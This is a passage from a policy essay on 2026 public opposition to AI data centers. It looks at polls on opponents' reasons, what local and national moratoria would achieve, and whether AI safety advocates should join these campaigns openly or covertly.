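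Congress has a better claim to make that decision. The AI Now Institute also favors a federal moratorium, but its reason is that local harms spread. A data center in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole service region, and developers respond to local opposition by moving to a neighboring jurisdiction, as one did when it moved a project from Memphis across the state line. Even if Congress decided, people abroad would have no vote, though the Sanders bill's export ban would affect them.

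Ballot measures have the most procedural legitimacy because voters decide directly after a public campaign. In New York and Texas, a single official ordered the pause, and Singapore's government imposed one without announcing it.

The approval process can also fail a project's opponents. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) report that after officials in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build. Residents who have seen this happen may reasonably doubt that hearings have much effect on the outcome.

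### What opponents object to

Most national polls in 2026 found majorities against a data center nearby, but they asked about reasons in different ways. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the reasons opponents wrote in their own words. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave opponents three possible reasons, none of them about AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced them.

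| Poll | Oppose a site nearby | How it asked about reasons | Main answers from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 71% | Own words | Resource use (half), quality of life (about a fifth), costs (about a fifth) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 65% | Three reasons offered | Electricity costs (72%), water use (64%), noise (41%) |
| University of Virginia | 65% | Five factors rated | Nearly 80% weighed all five, including AI development |

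Gallup attributes most of the remaining opposition to concerns about AI. Masley, who has challenged many claims about data centers' water and electricity use, estimates that 14 to 27% of opponents mentioned AI. The range is wide because Gallup counted general dislike of AI and specific worries about it separately, without saying how many people expressed both. He writes in another essay that very few people wrote anything like the fears that motivate AI safety advocates. The Virginia survey suggests that many more opponents will say AI matters to them if a pollster brings it up.

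Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found more uncertainty in January. About 39% of adults thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 38% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, but more people thought they were good than bad for local jobs and tax revenue. A quarter had heard nothing about data centers. Those who had heard a lot were the most negative, so publicity alone may not increase support for them.

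Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied what people write when no pollster is asking. They collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and used a language model to label each one as for, against or neutral, and to explain the label. They then grouped the explanations for the 243 posts against data centers by similarity:

- resource use and scarcity (43%)
- disputed approvals and secrecy (34%)
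- political opposition, including calls for a pause (13%)
- political and corporate accountability (8%)

None of the groups is about the danger of advanced AI. The method may have missed some of that concern, because the labeling rules counted complaints about resources, costs and health as opposition but didn't mention complaints about AI. Reddit users also aren't typical of the communities where companies build data centers. Still, the large share for secrecy is useful, because a poll that offers only electricity, water and noise as answers can't detect it. If AI safety advocates hid their purpose, they would be repeating the secrecy that made many residents distrust developers.

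### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Some observers think complaints about water and noise reflect broader grievances. The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people dislike and distrust AI, technology companies, big money and construction in general, and then use whatever complaint is available. A data center gives them something physical to oppose. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

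That figure doesn't prove a hidden motive, because people can worry about water after reading about a shortage elsewhere. Masley thinks years of alarming news coverage explain most of the opposition. He also notes that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Amazon's warehouses remain popular, which would be odd if people opposed data centers mainly to punish technology companies. But he acknowledges that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, so AI probably plays some part.

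Changing views of AI can't easily explain the rise in opposition to local data centers. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition rose from 49 to 61% between early spring and midsummer, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at roughly 40%.

The survey also found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet opposition to a local data center was almost the same in both groups, at 64% and 60%. If people opposed data centers mostly because they opposed AI, the heaviest users should have been much less opposed.

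### Whether opponents have agreed to slow AI

A person who votes to protect the town's water hasn't thereby agreed to slow frontier AI. Many opponents would accept a data center on better terms. In the Virginia survey, the median person who didn't support a local site would have changed their mind for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000, although 22% wanted more than $1 million. *Polling Memo* (2026), by the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, found that voters favored data centers by 25 points if they ran on clean energy. That poll dates from the start of the year, before opposition rose sharply, but it also suggests that support depends on the terms.

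Many of the same people do want the government to regulate AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said it had done too little, and 61% opposed a local data center. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share holding both views would be at least

61% + 68% − 100% = 29%.

It would be at most 61%, but someone who wants more regulation, such as rules on privacy or deepfakes, may still be happy for AI to improve quickly.

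Support for a national construction halt is closer to consent. A May poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, found that 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans backed one. Milltown's poll found 49% in favor of a moratorium and 16% against. Supporters want to stop construction, though not necessarily because of AI. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether they would still want the halt if data centers paid all their own costs and used no local water.

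The same question can separate an honest mixed motive from a pretext. An organizer who believes the county is short of water and also fears advanced AI isn't deceiving anyone by talking about water. Suppose the developer then switches to dry cooling and pays for a new substation. Neighbors who objected over water and bills can now accept the project, but anyone who wanted to slow AI has to find another objection, and the developer will have spent money on changes that were never going to win that person's support.

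### Whether a pause does what its supporters promise

Officials can keep the local promise behind a pause if they use the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that officials need to gather data, make companies disclose more, and bring legislators, residents and industry together. Otherwise the same dispute will return when the pause ends.

A promise to slow AI is much harder to keep. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers moved elsewhere. The earlier formula for compute delays can show what this implies. If capacity triples every year, a delay of 10 hours corresponds to losing

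1 − 3^(−10/8,760) = about 0.13% of capacity.

That may be reasonable for a state with little AI construction, such as New York, but it is far too low for Texas, which has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Masley also says that, as far as he knows, no local block has affected a major training campus. Local opposition has at least helped to delay OpenAI's site in New Mexico, but that is one of dozens of projects.

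An activist who told voters that their county's moratorium would slow frontier AI would therefore mislead them, as would one who exaggerated a data center's water use. Advocates of a national halt could honestly claim a larger effect, especially if the halt also stopped companies from installing new chips in existing buildings.

### The case for joining the opposition

Some people who fear advanced AI want to support local campaigns against data centers. Congress hasn't regulated frontier models, but towns and counties already control land that AI companies need. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* quotes Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, who says that people who can't stop Anthropic from distributing Claude can still object to construction at a city council meeting. In the same article, Astra Taylor and Saul Levin argue that a fight over land use can also be a way to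 oppose job losses, deepfakes and autonomous weapons.

The campaigns also reach people AI safety groups don't. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan on the same side, and presents this as the start of a broad movement against the power of technology billionaires. More than 520 organizations signed a June letter calling for a national moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The signers include Greenpeace, Americans for Financial Reform and Good Jobs First.

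AI safety advocates have struggled to build anything so large. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they raised the alarm before they had a coalition that could turn ordinary people's anger into political action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The essay concludes that extinction is a poor way to start a conversation with the public, though it doesn't dismiss the risk. This is a reason for advocates to begin with jobs or power bills, but not to hide their concern about extinction from people who ask.

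Some advocates would also use local campaigns to start a debate about AI models. They suggest adding a clause to a county's data center ban that forbids companies from offering untested frontier models there, or putting a similar clause on a state ballot. Supporters know that a county probably couldn't enforce the clause. They want people to ask what an "untested model" is, and even a ballot measure that fails would put the question to every voter. This approach is at least open about its aim, but the clause could give developers another argument against the whole ban, including the parts that protect local water.

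Finally, supporters hope to gain time. A delay of a few weeks could matter if lawmakers were about to pass a law on frontier AI, but local pauses follow local schedules, which aren't tied to votes in Congress.

### The case against

Masley shares the fear of advanced AI but thinks the campaigns are neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. He worries most about honesty. AI safety advocates already ask people to believe things that sound extreme, so getting caught using a bad statistic hurts them more than it hurts most groups. People who join because of false claims about water may also leave when they learn the truth. He says he knows of no AI safety group that promotes such claims.

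A good reply is that some of the complaints are true. An advocate could, without exaggerating, support Newton County, Georgia, in refusing a developer 6 million gallons of water a day. But allies elsewhere will keep repeating the 267% figure for electricity bills, and an advocate who cares about accuracy will sometimes have to contradict them in public.

Masley also thinks a shortage of data centers would hurt users before it hurt training. The public would then have less experience of what AI can do, just as AI became more dangerous. But companies that lost customers would have less money for the next model, so the shortage would affect training too.

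He also worries that politicians could get credit for a symbolic act. If voters come to see a data center ban as the toughest position on AI, politicians could satisfy them by supporting one, and a later bill to regulate models may look unnecessary. There is little sign of this so far. The share of Americans who wanted more AI regulation stayed at 68% while opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, and Bernie Sanders followed his moratorium bill with one to ban superintelligence. But public attention could still fade after a major moratorium passed.

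Critics of the Sanders bill within AI safety worry that it could make AI regulation a partisan issue. Because the bill comes from the left and is backed mostly by environmental groups, opponents could dismiss every later AI rule as part of the same agenda. The critics also worry that advocates would use up political influence on a bill with almost no chance of passing, when they could be explaining the risk of AI-designed bioweapons or working toward a treaty on superintelligence.

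The polls give this argument some support. Majorities in both parties back a halt, but the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll in which 53% of Kamala Harris's voters and 33% of Donald Trump's opposed data centers within three miles of their homes. It also reports that opposition is growing faster among Democrats. Nearly a quarter of the Democrats who won seats in Congress in November supported a ban or moratorium, but almost none of the Republicans did. Supporters can answer that a bill may make a pause on AI easier to discuss even if it never passes, and some critics agree that this would be good.

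Moving data centers could also make AI harder to govern. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* warns that blocked sites may go to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Masley adds that many small sites would be harder to find and watch than a few gigantic campuses. The Sanders bill includes an export ban meant to prevent a move abroad, but county moratoria have no such protection. Masley accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

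Other critics think a pause distracts from regulation. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" and predicts it would concentrate wealth further. That could well happen if a halt made existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, since the richest companies own many of them and can outbid others for the rest. Brookings objects that pauses may quiet residents for a while without giving them lasting oversight of the sites companies do build.

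Depp (2026), writing from a free-market perspective in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, argues that a pause adds no power plants or transformers. He proposes that developers pay deposits, minimum bills and the full cost of the equipment they need. He concedes that secrecy has deepened public distrust and that residents are entitled to ask about noise, water and tax breaks.

Brookings and Depp could both be right about the rules that should follow a pause, but a county may need a short pause to write them while developers still need its permits. This argument doesn't justify a pause whose supporters hope the rules will never be finished.

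Schneier and Nathan Sanders take a middle position. They think residents have legitimate complaints about land, energy prices and how few jobs data centers create, but find that protests mostly defeat speculative projects at an early stage, while well-funded ones get built. AI companies may prefer a fight over buildings to one over how they use their products and political influence. Schneier and Sanders call opposition to data centers "just a starting point". They also want publicly controlled AI systems, and they want states to regulate AI and tax AI computing.

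Schneier and Nathan Sanders's program would outlast any single pause, but AI safety advocates couldn't adopt all of it. The two think that the greatest danger is the concentration of wealth and power, and that much of the AI companies' talk of safety is marketing. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the same division across the wider movement, where some people fear human extinction and others think that fear is industry hype.

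### Open coalition or silent use

AI safety advocates could join the campaigns in two ways. In an open coalition, they would say that they want to slow AI and why, and work with groups that have other reasons. The American Association of University Professors did something like this when it endorsed the Sanders bill, saying the pause would protect both "local communities and humanity". In silent use, advocates would fund or organize campaigns over water and noise without disclosing their own aim.

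| Objection | AI safety is a declared reason | Only local complaints are mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons are not the real ones | Does not apply | Applies fully |
| A county has no authority over AI | Applies, and may weaken the measure in court | Easier to avoid in court, but residents still haven't agreed to slow AI |
| A local pause barely slows frontier AI | Applies, but voters can take it into account | Applies, and voters can't judge a purpose they don't know about |
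| Allies will settle for lower bills or cleaner power | Applies, but everyone knows it in advance | Applies, and advocates can't object without revealing their aim |
| AI safety becomes a partisan cause | Applies from the start | Applies if the secret comes out |
| A pause replaces rules on AI models | Weaker, if the coalition asks for both | Applies fully, since nobody is asking for those rules |

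Using local limits to slow AI without saying so has two advantages. It keeps AI out of a county's legal findings, and it avoids dividing neighbors who might disagree about extinction risk. Both depend on secrecy, which is hard to maintain in a campaign with hundreds of local groups. Commentators have already accused China of secretly driving the opposition, though Masley and Brookings both reject that explanation. If a reporter found that an AI safety group had been funding water campaigns, developers could use the story against residents who had nothing to do with it.

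Secrecy also defeats much of the campaign's purpose, because advocates want the public to take advanced AI seriously, and a campaign that never mentions it can't persuade anyone to do so. If the campaign wins, officials will learn only that voters care about water, and they will write rules about water. A company that meets those rules can build a data center of any size and train any model there.

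An open coalition has to accept a smaller role for local government. A state legislature or Congress can debate AI safety as a reason for a pause and vote on it. Advocates can also raise AI safety at a county's public hearing, but they should support a county moratorium only if the local evidence would justify it without any concern about AI. That standard would rule out many of the moratoria that could slow AI the most, because the companies building the largest sites can often afford to fix the local problems.
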